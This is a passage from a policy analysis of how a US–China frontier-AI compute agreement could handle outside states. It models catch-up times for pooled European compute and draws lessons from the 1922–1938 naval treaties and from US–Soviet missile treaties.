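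For chips, one paper relies on public supercomputers and five EU gigafactories with at least 100,000 chips each by 2027. It concludes that pooled capacity would probably be enough to produce frontier models within a few years, but that keeping up afterward would take much more investment.

### What pooling does to the catch-up time

The Blueprint counts 79,000 H100-equivalents in known clusters in the six G7 countries other than the United States as of October 2025, compared with 1,079,000 in the United States. The count includes only some of each country's chips, but the ratio of 7.3 percent is a starting point for the catch-up formula.

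Under the square-root rule, a pool of *n* equal countries does research only √*n* times as fast as one of them. Six countries that each had 1.2 percent of American compute would have a *k* of 0.11 separately and 0.27 together. With a lag of 12 months, the catch-up time is (1/*g*) ln(1 + 0.5/0.11), or about 30 months, for one country alone and about 18 months for all six together.

| Chips in one program | Share of US total | Catch-up time if compute doubles every 6 months | Catch-up time with no new chips |
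|---|---|---|---|
| One of six equal countries | 1.2% | 30 months | 78 months |
| Two of them | 2.4% | 25 months | 55 months |
| All six | 7.3% | 18 months | 32 months |
| One large gigafactory, if complete | 0.8% | 32 months | 95 months |
| All seven gigafactories, if complete | 5% | 20 months | 39 months |

Pooling matters most when countries cannot buy more chips. Six countries together could finish with more than two years left in a five-year pause, while one country alone could not finish in time. An agreement that cut off chip sales to third states would give them a strong reason to combine the chips they had. Their actual shares are uneven, so pooling would help some members more than others. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found no major AI cluster publicly known to be operating in Italy.

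The six-country figure assumes that governments could take over every cluster on their soil. If American companies controlled half of this compute, the remaining pool would have 3.7 percent of the American total, and its catch-up time with no new chips would rise from 32 months to 45. Half is close to American companies' share of data center projects outside the United States in Richardson and colleagues' data.

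Waiting for the gigafactories would take even longer. Suppose the parties pause in December 2026, all seven sites finish their first phase in December 2028 and their second in December 2030, and no further chips arrive. By December 2030, a program using the first-phase chips, about 625,000 H100-equivalents, would have repeated 3.5 of the leader's 8.7 months of research. Repeating the rest at the completed sites would take another 23 months, so the program would catch up **71 months** after the pause began. A European program trying to reach the frontier during a pause would have to start with chips already in private hands.

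### Cost, speed and politics

The cost of staying at the frontier has risen faster than Abecassis and colleagues projected. They expected the hardware in the leading cluster to cost $5.7 billion in 2026 and $20.6 billion in 2028, but warned that their method was unreliable and cited much higher forecasts. At $38 billion per gigawatt, 80 percent of it for computing equipment, the hardware already running at OpenAI's Abilene site cost about $25 billion. The whole €30 billion gigafactory program would pay for little more than one site like Abilene.

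For the 18-month figure in the table, the six countries would have to expand from about 2.2 million H100-equivalents to 18 million, which would cost even more, roughly $500 billion at today's prices. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect the largest American technology companies to spend $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026 alone, so the sum is conceivable for six rich countries, but none of their governments has proposed anything close to it.

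The Oxford proposal argues that a partnership need not match American spending, because better algorithms can replace some of the chips. It cites DeepSeek and Mistral, which came fairly close to the frontier at lower cost. If the pool did twice as much research with each chip as the formula assumes, its catch-up time would fall from 18 months to 11. The amount of research the pool could do with each chip is the most important uncertainty in the proposal's case. However, American companies also look for better algorithms and can test more of them.

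Speed is a clearer problem. In June 2025 OpenAI received its first chips in Abilene, Texas, and the European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in building gigafactories. By December the Abilene site had about 100,000 chips running, and the Commission had not yet called for bids. The five sites forecast in the Oxford paper for 2027 are now unlikely to open before mid-2028, and each will have fewer than 100,000 chips in its first phase. A partnership that also included Japan, Canada and India would probably take longer than the EU, which has a common budget.

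The members would also disagree about who gets the core sites and who may use the models for military purposes. Even access to electricity is contentious within Europe. Stan (2026) reports in *France's energy advantage is its AI edge, if it keeps it* that Mistral wants France to reserve its cheap nuclear power for European companies instead of selling it to American ones. Schwab and colleagues summarize the views of the political analyst Anton Leicht, who considers the drive for sovereignty a mistake that leaves these countries on a "permanent periphery" and thinks they can achieve more by governing how people use AI.

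The partnership would depend on American chips, as Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge in their notes, and this may be the decisive obstacle. The European Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure supplies, but these would not override an American export ban. Under a US–China agreement, the United States would have a reason to impose such a ban on any group of countries openly trying to pass the paused frontier.

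A partnership could still make an agreement easier to extend to its members, because the parties could negotiate with one organization that controlled most of the members' large training runs instead of with each government separately. The members might equally use their joint strength to demand higher limits or refuse to join, as France and Italy refused the main limits of the 1930 London Naval Treaty.

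### A coalition led by the United States

Phillips-Robins and colleagues want democracies to pool land, electricity, capital and supply chains, with the United States in the lead. Companies would build the data centers, and each country would approve the others' projects faster. The governments would also coordinate industrial policy on critical minerals, research AI security together, and agree on how to report incidents.

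The proposal rests on a financial model of a 100-megawatt data center in ten countries. In the United States, a one-year delay costs about $550 million over the center's life, while doubling electricity prices costs $441 million. The proposal therefore advises governments to shorten the wait for permits and grid connections before offering subsidies. It describes its results as tentative because companies keep much of the relevant data private. If they are right, the EU's advance purchases of computing time address a smaller problem than the 42 months it takes to build a data center in Germany.

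The two proposals would have opposite effects on a US–China agreement. Under the Oxford plan, the members would own the models and avoid foreign-owned chips as far as possible, so neither Washington nor Beijing could order a training run to stop. The Carnegie coalition would probably leave much of the new compute with American companies, which would have to obey American orders. That would reduce the danger of an independent program in Europe, but Chinese negotiators could treat every data center in the coalition as reserve compute for the United States, as they might treat the one in Abu Dhabi.

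The coalition also aims to keep democracies clearly ahead of authoritarian states, which China could hardly accept in a treaty. The proposal defends this lead partly on the grounds that a close race would push developers to neglect safety. A cap acceptable to both the United States and China would have to limit the lead or compensate China for it. The United States would not fully control the coalition either. The proposal notes that a host government can tax and inspect a data center, and that a threat to take even a few percent of the world's compute offline would give it real bargaining power.

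### The Paris Call

France has also gathered support for a voluntary agreement on AI safety, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on November 9, 2026. They promised to have outsiders test AI systems "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

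The Call leaves its signers free to buy chips and train larger models. If the signers passed on its alerts, they could still help the parties to a US–China limit by showing that a program in a third state had produced something dangerous. But an alert would usually come after the training run had finished, when much of the response window had passed. The EU's AI Act is more useful for early detection. Schwab and colleagues examined 20 jurisdictions outside the United States and China and found that only the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

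## The naval treaties of 1922 to 1938

Between the two world wars, the leading naval powers limited their fleets by treaty, while countries not bound by the limits kept building warships. The negotiators had expected this and written rules for it, which their governments later used.

### The Washington ratios

In February 1922 the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty in Washington that capped the total tonnage of each country's capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). The treaty allowed 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy, a ratio of 5:5:3:1.67:1.67 (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922). No capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches.

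Nobody calculated these ratios from what each country needed. Arthur Balfour, the chief British negotiator, called the ratio "a practical principle of easy application" (Hall 1982, *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*). Many Japanese officers resented being held to 60 percent of the American fleet, much as Indian officials later resented the 1967 cutoff in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

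In 1922, the countries outside the treaty had negligible navies. Even so, the treaty barred shipyards in the five member countries from building warships for outsiders that exceeded its limits for each type, and it barred the five governments from selling or giving their warships to foreign navies. A US–China agreement would need a similar rule for data centers that American companies build abroad.

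The Washington Treaty did not limit how many cruisers, destroyers or submarines a navy could have. It limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, and navies responded by designing cruisers as close to those limits as they could. By 1929 Britain and the United States were close to a race to build cruisers.

### Three parties and two outsiders

The London Treaty of April 1930 prevented that race. Its main limits, in Part III, applied to only three of the five powers. The table gives these limits in tons, from NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*.

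| | United States | British Commonwealth | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruisers with guns over 6.1 inches | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 |
| Other cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 |
| Total | 526,200 | 541,700 | 367,050 |

France and Italy signed the treaty but stayed out of Part III. Italy wanted the right to a fleet as large as France's, and France refused. British diplomats spent almost a year on a compromise and announced full agreement in March 1931. The agreement failed within weeks, after news of a planned customs union between Germany and Austria frightened the French government.

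Britain had the most to fear from this gap. Its main sea route to India and the Far East ran through the Mediterranean, between the French and Italian fleets, while the United States and Japan had no comparable interest there. Hall thinks Britain accepted the risk because it hoped to bring France and Italy in later and cared more about limiting the American and Japanese navies. A US–China agreement could also leave one party more exposed than the other, since an Indian program would probably worry China more than the United States.

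### How the escalator clause worked

Britain's protection was Article 21, the escalator clause. It worked in four steps:

1. A party decides that new warships built by a country outside Part III have materially affected its national security. The party's own opinion is enough.
2. It notifies the other parties of the increase it needs, category by category, and gives its reasons.
3. It may then make the increase. The others have no veto, and the clause sets no waiting period and no maximum.
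4. Each of the other parties may make a proportionate increase in the same category, and all of them consult about the situation.

The clause covered only building by outsiders, so Britain could not cite new American cruisers as a reason to exceed its own limit. But under the fourth step, if Britain used the clause, its two treaty partners could build more too. If Britain responded to European building by adding 40,000 tons to its 150,000 tons of destroyers, an increase of 26.7 percent, the United States could also add 40,000 tons and Japan about 28,000, for a combined total of about 68,000.

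This helps explain why no party used the clause for years, even as France built more submarines than Britain had. Hall writes that Britain feared upsetting the balance among the three parties.

### The clause in use

The parties had to be within their limits on December 31, 1936, the day the treaty expired. That year Britain wanted to keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers that it was due to scrap by then, and it first hoped to settle the matter informally. The American secretary of state preferred that Britain invoke Article 21, and reserved the right to a proportionate increase (Hull, in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham)*).

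Britain invoked the clause in mid-July, in notes to the American and Japanese ambassadors, according to the New Zealand Herald's *Competitive Naval Policies* (1936). The clause was written for threats like the one Britain now faced from submarines, which navies hunted with destroyers. By Hall's account, twelve German submarines had entered service in 1935, adding to the threat from the French ones.

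*Naval Treaty*, a news report from that September on Papers Past, says the United States "very reluctantly" decided to keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers too. Japan claimed its 28,000 tons but did not have enough old destroyers to make up that amount, so it proposed to keep 15,598 tons of submarines as well. That would put Japan 30 percent over its submarine limit, although Britain had invoked the clause only for destroyers.

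The American government got around the problem by suggesting that Japan invoke Article 21 itself. *Memorandum by Messrs. William T. Turner and Eugene H. Dooman* records the statement American officials gave the Japanese embassy in December. In it, they accepted Japan as the "sole judge" of whether its security required the submarines, provided Japan used the clause. Japan cited the needs of national defense in the current international situation. In the same month, Britain prepared to use the clause again to keep five old cruisers, and the navy minister justified this to parliament by citing the worsening international situation (Hansard, 1936). Neither government mentioned any outsider's ships in its explanation, so within six months the one condition that limited the clause had become a formality.

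The practical harm was small because these ships were old and the treaty had only days left to run. However, a party that can decide for itself whether the clause applies can use an outsider as an excuse, and an AI version of the clause would carry the same risk.

### A new treaty without Japan

Japan had given notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington Treaty at the end of 1936. At a second London conference, which opened in December 1935, its delegates demanded the same upper limit as Britain and the United States. The other powers refused, and the Japanese delegation walked out in January 1936.

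Britain, the United States and France signed a new treaty in March 1936. It kept the 35,000-ton limit on each battleship and set maximum sizes for other types, but did not limit total tonnage. It also required each party to tell the others about a new warship at least four months before starting to build it. Italy, then under League of Nations sanctions for invading Ethiopia, did not join until December 1938.

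NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* contains two different rules for outsiders. One automatically raised the limit on battleship guns from 14 inches to 16 if any of the five Washington powers had not agreed to the 14-inch limit by April 1, 1937. Japan did not agree, so the limit rose, but too late for Britain, which had needed to order its guns in late 1936. The naval historian Matthew Wright explains on the website Navy General Board that all five of Britain's new battleships therefore got 14-inch guns, while the US Navy, on a slightly later schedule, was able to switch to 16-inch ones.

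The other rule, Article 25, replaced the escalator clause. It applied if a country outside the treaty authorized, built or acquired a ship that broke the treaty's size or gun limits. A party that wanted to respond had to state exactly how far it would depart from the limits and why. The parties then had three months to agree on keeping the departures as small as possible, after which each could do what it thought its security required. Unlike Article 21, Article 25 depended on a fact about a particular ship, and it made the parties talk before they built. Hall nevertheless considers the treaty's safeguards loopholes "big enough to steam a battleship through".

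### From 35,000 to 45,000 tons

Early in 1938 the three governments heard that Japan was building battleships of about 46,000 tons. They asked Japan whether this was true, and it refused to say. Article 25 required evidence of an oversized ship, and Hull (1938) admitted in a March 8 telegram, *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*, that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of one. But he thought Japan's silence was itself a threat to American security. A few days later he proposed telling the other parties that the silence left them no choice but to believe the reports (Hull, in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*).

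The reports were right. Japan had begun the first of its Yamato-class battleships in November 1937. The parties detected the construction within months but badly misjudged the ships' size. British and American officials expected them to displace at least 43,000 tons, but they displaced more than 60,000.

The United States, Britain and France disagreed about how to respond. The United States wanted no upper limit. Britain wanted a limit of about 40,000 tons, because it was short of money and its home dockyards could not take much larger ships. *Navy Strength* (Papers Past) reported in April that France did not intend to exceed 35,000 tons unless another European power did. On June 30 the three countries settled on 45,000 tons, which the British navy minister called the lowest figure they could agree on (Hansard (1938)). He said Britain would not build above 40,000 tons for the time being and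 hoped other European navies would do the same.

Japan's ships raised the limit by 29 percent for every party, including France, which had no plans to use the increase. The treaty still restrained the parties somewhat. American designers had begun the year with sketches for ships of just over 49,000 tons, but the US Navy built its Iowa class to the 45,000-ton limit, according to Navy General Board.

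### Side agreements with Germany and the Soviet Union

Britain also tried to bring outsiders under similar rules one at a time. In June 1935 it agreed that Germany could have a navy of up to 35 percent of British tonnage, and Germany promised to stay within that limit. The peace treaty of 1919 had allowed Germany far less, and France, another outsider, was so angry that it refused to discuss naval limits for about six months.

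After the 1936 treaty, Britain offered other countries agreements based on the treaty's ship limits and exchange of building plans. Germany and the Soviet Union would each accept only if the other did, so both signed on July 17, 1937. According to Hall, both received concessions. The Soviet Union could build seven cruisers with larger guns than the treaty allowed, and its Far Eastern fleet was exempt because Japan had accepted no limits. Germany could build five heavy cruisers, two more than before. Poland and the Scandinavian countries signed agreements in 1938, but talks with Turkey failed.

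These agreements had to change along with the main treaty. On the day the three parties adopted the 45,000-ton limit, Britain and Germany signed a protocol setting the same limit. Britain was still waiting for a Soviet answer, and it needed a separate protocol with Poland. Each additional agreement meant that one more government had to consent to any change in the limit.

Hall argues that the agreements of the later 1930s had no effect on what the signatories built, because they prohibited only what governments could not or did not want to build anyway. He concedes three unplanned benefits. The British and American navies learned to work together, and no new treaty limited the total tonnage of the democracies while leaving the aggressors free. Britain also thought it knew how large the German navy would be, so it may have spent less on battleships and more on the aircraft it needed in 1940.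 Germany renounced the 1935 agreement in April 1939.

### What the outsiders caused and what Japan caused

French, Italian, German and Soviet warship building made Britain less secure and gave it grounds to invoke the escalator clause for the first time, which raised the destroyer limit by about a quarter. Japan's departure did much more damage. It ended the limits on total tonnage, raised the gun limit from 14 to 16 inches, and led to the 45,000-ton battleship. By 1937 Japan was also an outsider, but a far more dangerous one than France or Italy, because the other parties had set their limits with its fleet in mind.

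The outsiders contributed little to Japan's withdrawal. Its delegates left over their demand for equality with the United States, which grew out of 14 years of resentment, the rise of the military in Japanese politics and the government's ambitions in China. Hall mentions the unlimited Soviet navy as one source of Japanese unease. He also blames the absence of France and Italy as much as Japan's conduct for the treaties' failure to end competition in numbers of ships. That seems too generous to Japan, since Part III lasted its full term without France and Italy, while the limits on total tonnage did not outlast Japan's membership.

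This is only mildly reassuring for a US–China agreement. In 1930 the British surface fleet was as strong as the French and Italian fleets combined, and no country could build a rival navy in two years. A third state with several gigawatts of AI chips could change its position much faster.

### The tonnage objection

The R Street Institute, a think tank, objects to using these treaties as a template for AI. Its *AI Dialogue with China* says "there is no equivalent of naval tonnage in the AI domain." It argues that an AI model's size is a poor guide to its abilities and that permitted research looks the same as forbidden research. It also treats the Washington Treaty as a warning, because Japan left and built freely after the other parties had spent years planning their navies around the limits.

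The warning is fair about Britain's 14-inch guns. But Hall finds that Britain and the United States kept their cruiser, destroyer and submarine fleets well below the treaty limits until the mid-1930s. They wanted to save money, expected no war soon, and thought the next conference might lower the limits.

Two fleets of equal tonnage could differ greatly in fighting power, and aircraft and submarines were making the battleship obsolete while diplomats were still negotiating over its tonnage. In 1935 American naval planners proposed counting one ton of submarine as three tons of destroyer, a rough conversion much like counting different chips in H100-equivalents. Tonnage was still useful because the treaties defined it exactly and governments had to report it for each new ship. The treaties provided for no inspections, but a warship was hard to hide. Governments could define and report chips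 and electric power in much the same way, even if nobody can measure what a model will be able to do. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes a cap on the computing power used to train a model, and uses the time companies take to build data centers to estimate how quickly an outsider could catch up.

The objection is stronger on two other points, construction speed and the value of the unit being counted. A battleship took years to build, while Finke notes that a company completed one frontier data center in about four months, so a count of chips goes out of date much sooner than a count of ships. A ton of warship also represented roughly the same capability throughout the treaties' life, because a warship launched in 1937 was not radically different from one completed 15 years earlier. Better algorithms, however, let developers train a stronger model on the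 same chips every year. The parties to an AI agreement would therefore have to lower the chip limit repeatedly to keep breakout time constant, whereas the naval powers could leave one table of tonnages in force for six years.

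## US–Soviet missile treaties and the forces of other countries

From 1972 to February 2026, the United States limited its nuclear forces through treaties with the Soviet Union and then Russia. Britain, France and China built nuclear missiles outside those limits, and North Korea later did too. The Soviet Union demanded compensation for the British and French missiles for 15 years, then dropped the demand. The United States left one treaty citing threats from outsiders and another partly because of China.

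### An escalator clause that one side refused

The *Interim Agreement* (1972) froze US and Soviet missile launchers for five years. It allowed the United States up to 710 launchers on 44 modern submarines and the Soviet Union up to 950 on 62. Nine days before the signing, the Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, read out a condition that the United States and its NATO allies could together have no more than 50 such submarines with 800 launchers. The United States had 41 of the submarines and 656 of the launchers, which left nine submarines and 144 launchers for Britain and France, about what they had or planned. If the allies exceeded their number, the Soviet Union would claim the right to a corresponding increase.

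Semenov was in effect claiming an escalator clause like the one in the 1930 naval treaty. The naval powers had all agreed to that clause, but the American negotiator, Gerard Smith, rejected Semenov's claim twice. Nobody tested the claim, because France's sixth missile submarine entered service only in the 1980s, after the agreement had expired.

The United States may have given the Soviet Union some compensation for allied forces without admitting it. The Soviet limit was 240 launchers higher than the American one, and the 144 allied launchers would account for 60 percent of that gap. Schroeder (1987), in *Arms control and British and French nuclear forces*, reports one analyst's view that the gap was a tacit answer to Soviet concerns about the allies. She is skeptical and attributes it to an American wish to contain the growing Soviet submarine force. In 1974 the two governments agreed on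 equal limits of 2,400 missile launchers and bombers each, and Moscow dropped its claim for the time being. Soviet officials said they had kept their advantage in heavy missiles as compensation. Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, said there was no compensation, and this ambiguity let both governments accept the deal.

Soviet negotiators also feared that the United States would evade its limits by giving restricted weapons to allies, and pointed to the American sale of Polaris submarine missiles to Britain. Chinese negotiators could make the same complaint about American-run chips in the Gulf.

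Britain and France had their own reasons to stay out of the talks. According to the PIR Center (2025), a Russian research institute, their forces were still too weak for them to accept limits and be sure of striking back after a Soviet attack. They also feared that joining would tie them more closely to American war plans. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to end its nuclear cooperation with them, and Britain in particular could not do without that cooperation.

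### Counting warheads in Europe

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach all of Western Europe but not the United States. NATO decided in 1979 to station 572 American missiles in Europe from late 1983 unless negotiations made them unnecessary. In November 1981 President Reagan offered to cancel the deployment if the Soviet Union scrapped all its intermediate-range missiles, a proposal known as the zero option. Soviet leaders replied that British and French missiles already balanced theirs.

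The table gives the count in the CIA's *Soviet Strategy To Derail US INF Deployment* (1983), from February of that year.

| | Missiles | Warheads |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet SS-20 | 243 | 729 |
| Older Soviet missiles (SS-4 and SS-5) | 250 | 250 |
| **Soviet total** | **493** | **979** |
| French, on land | 18 | 18 |
| French, on submarines | 80 | 80 |
| British, on submarines | 64 | 64 |
| **British and French total** | **162** | **162** |
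| American missiles of this range in Europe | 0 | 0 |

In December 1982 the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, offered to cut his missiles in Europe to 162 if the United States deployed none there. This would have matched the number of British and French missiles, but 162 SS-20s carried 486 warheads, three times the CIA's count of British and French warheads.

In May 1983 Andropov said he was willing to count warheads instead of missiles. Time's *Diplomacy* noted that he still insisted on including the allies. This raised a new difficulty because the CIA had counted one warhead for each British missile. Schroeder writes that these missiles had carried three warheads that could not be aimed separately, and that Britain began replacing them in 1982 with a design that carried two. By her figures, the allies had between 226 and 290 warheads. She calculates that Andropov's new offer would have left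 him 145 SS-20s with 435 warheads, 17 fewer missiles than his old offer. Moscow apparently attributed far more warheads to the allies than either the CIA or Schroeder did, though nobody disputed the number of missiles.

A matching rule would also have tied the Soviet limit to British and French plans. Britain planned to have as many as 512 submarine warheads in the 1990s, and France 592. To match those 1,104 warheads, the Soviet Union could have kept 368 SS-20s with three warheads each, one and a half times as many missiles as it had in Europe when it was offering to reduce them.

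The British government argued that its missiles did not belong in these talks. In a letter to Andropov that September, Thatcher (1983) called them weapons of last resort and said they were equivalent to less than 3 percent of the Soviet strategic force. She would reconsider if the US and Soviet arsenals shrank very substantially. France set similar conditions and objected that Moscow was asking for a force equal to those of the United States, Britain and France combined.

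It is unclear how much the allied missiles worried Soviet leaders. The missiles could destroy Soviet cities and were about to become much more capable. But the CIA thought Moscow's main aim was to stop the American deployment and divide NATO, and the PIR Center also thinks Moscow probably used the issue as leverage. A party to a negotiation can have a real grievance about a country outside it and still exaggerate that grievance to gain leverage.

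The negotiators came closest to a compromise with a package that did not mention the allies. On a walk in the woods near Geneva in July 1982, the American Paul Nitze and his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, agreed that the Soviet Union would keep 75 SS-20s in Europe and the United States would deploy 75 launchers with 300 slower cruise missiles. Of the two countries, only the Soviet Union would have had land-based ballistic missiles of this range. Schroeder points out that Soviet leaders could have seen this as compensation for the British and French missiles. Both governments rejected the package, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks in November 1983 as the American missiles arrived.

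### Why Moscow stopped counting the allies

The British and French forces were still growing when Mikhail Gorbachev dropped the demand. Before his summit with Reagan at Reykjavik in October 1986, his adviser Anatoly Chernyaev urged him to propose removing all medium-range missiles from Europe and to leave the British and French forces aside. Holloway writes in *The Soviet Preparation for Reykjavik* that Gorbachev adopted most of this advice over a more cautious draft from military and diplomatic officials. He told the Politburo that unless the Soviet Union gave way on specific questions, even very important ones, it would be drawn into an arms race "beyond our strength".

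At Reykjavik, Gorbachev made the concession as part of a package that would also have restricted Reagan's planned missile defenses, and the package failed. *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, by Savranskaya and Blanton, describes how he came to separate the missiles in Europe from the rest of the package. Soviet scientists had persuaded him that the American defenses were unlikely to work. In February 1987 another adviser, Alexander Yakovlev, argued that Gorbachev needed a quick agreement on the missiles in Europe if he wanted a larger treaty while Reagan was still in office. The Politburo agreed the next day.

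The two leaders signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty that December. It banned all of both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, and the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles, more than two thirds of them Soviet. France kept its 18 land-based missiles, although their range was within the banned limits.

Moscow could ignore the British and French missiles because the INF Treaty left most of the Soviet arsenal in place. The treaty covered only about 4 percent of the world's roughly 55,000 nuclear weapons, according to *Nuclear weapons*, a survey of the year's developments. The Soviet Union still had thousands of long-range warheads that could reach Britain and France. In March 1987 the chief of the Soviet general staff, Sergei Akhromeyev, said that London and Paris would eventually have to join the disarmament process.

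West Germany owned 72 Pershing IA missiles, but the United States controlled their nuclear warheads, so Soviet negotiators could reasonably treat the missiles as partly American. Chancellor Helmut Kohl agreed in the summer of 1987 to scrap them. Britain and France, whose warheads the United States did not control, made no comparable concession.

### Leaving the missile defense treaty

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, signed the same day as the Interim Agreement, limited each country to missile defenses at two sites, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the accords. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one site with at most 100 interceptors. The negotiators reasoned that if one country could shoot down most incoming missiles, the other would build more missiles to get through.

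Either party could leave on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had endangered its supreme interests. (Finke suggests four months for an AI agreement.) In May 1972 Smith had said that a failure to agree on fuller limits on offensive weapons within five years would qualify. The five years passed without such an agreement, but the United States stayed in the treaty.

The United States gave notice on December 13, 2001, that it would withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. President George W. Bush said the treaty prevented the country from defending itself against terrorists and "rogue states", by which American officials mainly meant North Korea, Iran and Iraq. The formal notice cited states and groups outside the treaty that were seeking weapons of mass destruction, and states that were developing long-range missiles. The notice contained no accusation that Russia had violated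 the treaty. The withdrawal took effect in June 2002.

The threat was real but developed more slowly than officials had feared. North Korea fired a three-stage rocket over Japan in 1998 but did not test a missile of intercontinental range until 2017. By then the United States had 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, fewer than half as many as the treaty had allowed. The treaty would still have prohibited this deployment, because it banned a defense of the whole country and the one permitted American site was in North Dakota. President Clinton had asked Russia to amend the treaty to allow a site in Alaska, but Russia had refused.

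North Korea therefore explains why American leaders wanted some missile defense, but it does less to explain why the Bush administration wanted no limits at all. Several of its senior officials had long considered the treaty a relic of the Cold War and wanted to test sea-based and other mobile defenses that it banned. Russia was also weak at the time, so leaving the treaty seemed to carry little risk. Vladimir Putin called the withdrawal a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security, and he signed a new treaty on offensive weapons before the withdrawal took effect.

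The harms of the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty appeared later. In 2018 Putin presented several new nuclear weapons designed to get past missile defenses and described them as Russia's answer to the withdrawal. An earlier US administration had justified missile defense by pointing to North Korea, but in January 2025 President Trump ordered a shield for the whole United States against missiles from any adversary, including major powers such as Russia and China.

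The kind of compensation Semenov wanted could not have solved this problem. British and French missiles threatened only the Soviet Union and belonged to American allies, so the two parties could at least argue about whose total to count them in. North Korea's missiles belonged in neither total, but the American response to them affected Russia, since interceptors that can stop a North Korean warhead might also stop a Russian one. The parties to an AI agreement could face the same difficulty if one of them restarted its own program to stay ahead of a third state, because that program would also affect the other party.

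### China and the end of the INF Treaty

China never joined the INF Treaty, and it built up the kind of missile the treaty banned. In April 2017 Admiral Harry Harris, the commander of American forces in the Pacific, told Congress that China had more than 2,000 ballistic and cruise missiles and that about 95 percent of them would violate the treaty if China belonged to it. In 2024 the Pentagon estimated that China had 1,300 medium-range and 500 intermediate-range ballistic missiles, along with 400 ground-launched cruise missiles. These 2,200 missiles, many of them with conventional warheads, equal about four fifths of the number that the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed under the treaty.

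The British and French forces of 1983 were small compared with those of the United States and the Soviet Union. The United States had no equivalent of China's missiles, because the treaty had set the American number at zero. A limit that lets both parties keep large forces can work even if an outside country has a fairly large force, but a complete ban leaves only outsiders with the banned weapons. France's 18 missiles were too few to matter, and France was an ally of the United States, which had more reason than the Soviet Union to care about the ban in Asia.

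Even so, the legal reason the United States gave for leaving was that Russia had violated the treaty. In 2014 it accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a range the treaty banned. It later identified the missile as the 9M729, and its NATO allies endorsed the finding in 2018. Russia denied the accusation, said the missile's range was 480 kilometers, and claimed that American launchers in Romania broke the treaty. The United States announced in October 2018 that it would withdraw and gave formal notice in February 2019. The treaty ended on August 2 (National Security Archive, 2019).

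There is good evidence that China also influenced the US decision to leave the treaty. When Trump announced the decision, he complained that China was building missiles that the treaty barred the United States from building. His national security adviser, John Bolton, had argued in 2011 that the United States should leave the treaty unless it could be extended to China and other countries. That was three years before Washington publicly accused Russia of violating it. The day after the treaty ended, Defense Secretary Mark Esper said he wanted to place new intermediate-range missiles in Asia, and in 2024 the US Army took a launcher for them to the Philippines.

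The Russian violation was probably enough to end the treaty eventually, since one party cannot keep observing a ban indefinitely while the other breaks it. China's build-up made American officials less interested in saving it. Even if Russia had destroyed every 9M729, the United States and Russia would have been the only large military powers in the western Pacific without missiles of the banned type. However, the treaty never restricted missiles on ships and aircraft, and the United States had thousands of those.

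Russia had also objected to other countries' missiles. In 2007 Putin complained that North and South Korea, India, Iran, Pakistan and Israel had or were developing missiles that only Russia and the United States had to forgo. He did not mention China. That October Russia and the United States together invited other countries to accept the same ban, but no country with a significant force of such missiles did. In February 2019 Yang Jiechi, then China's most senior diplomat, said that China developed its missiles for its own defense and therefore opposed making the treaty multilateral.

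After the treaty ended, Russia said it would not deploy such missiles in any region unless the United States did so first. In August 2025 it announced that it no longer considered itself bound by this promise, citing American deployments in Europe and Asia.

### New START and Beijing's answer

The last treaty between the two countries, New START, took effect in 2011 and limited each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. It was due to expire in February 2021, and the two presidents could extend it once, for up to five years. In 2020 the Trump administration wanted China in any new agreement. Its negotiator, Marshall Billingslea, invited Chinese officials to talks in Vienna. When they did not come, he posted a photograph of empty seats behind Chinese flags.

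Fu Cong, the head of arms control at China's foreign ministry, replied that July that China would be happy to join the next day if the United States came down to China's level. The United States then had a stockpile of about 3,800 warheads, and the Pentagon estimated that China had a little over 200. Fu knew Washington would not accept, but he was making much the same argument Thatcher had made to Andropov, that the countries with the largest arsenals should cut first.

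That argument has weakened as China's arsenal has grown. The Pentagon estimated the arsenal at more than 600 warheads in 2024 and expects more than 1,000 by 2030. China keeps most of its warheads in storage, so its total is not directly comparable with the 1,550 that each party could deploy, but it is far more than 3 percent of either party's arsenal.

Russian officials answered the American demand by reviving their own. If China had to join, they said, so should Britain and France. The two demands cannot both be met by raising limits. Let *U* be the American limit and *R* the Russian one, with *C* Chinese warheads and *A* British and French ones outside the treaty. If the United States insists on matching Russia and China together, and Russia on matching the United States and its allies, then

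*U* ≥ *R* + *C* and *R* ≥ *U* + *A*.

Adding the two inequalities gives 0 ≥ *A* + *C*, which is true only if the outsiders have no warheads. Either the outsiders must accept limits, or at least one party must accept being outnumbered by the others combined, as the Soviet Union did in 1987.

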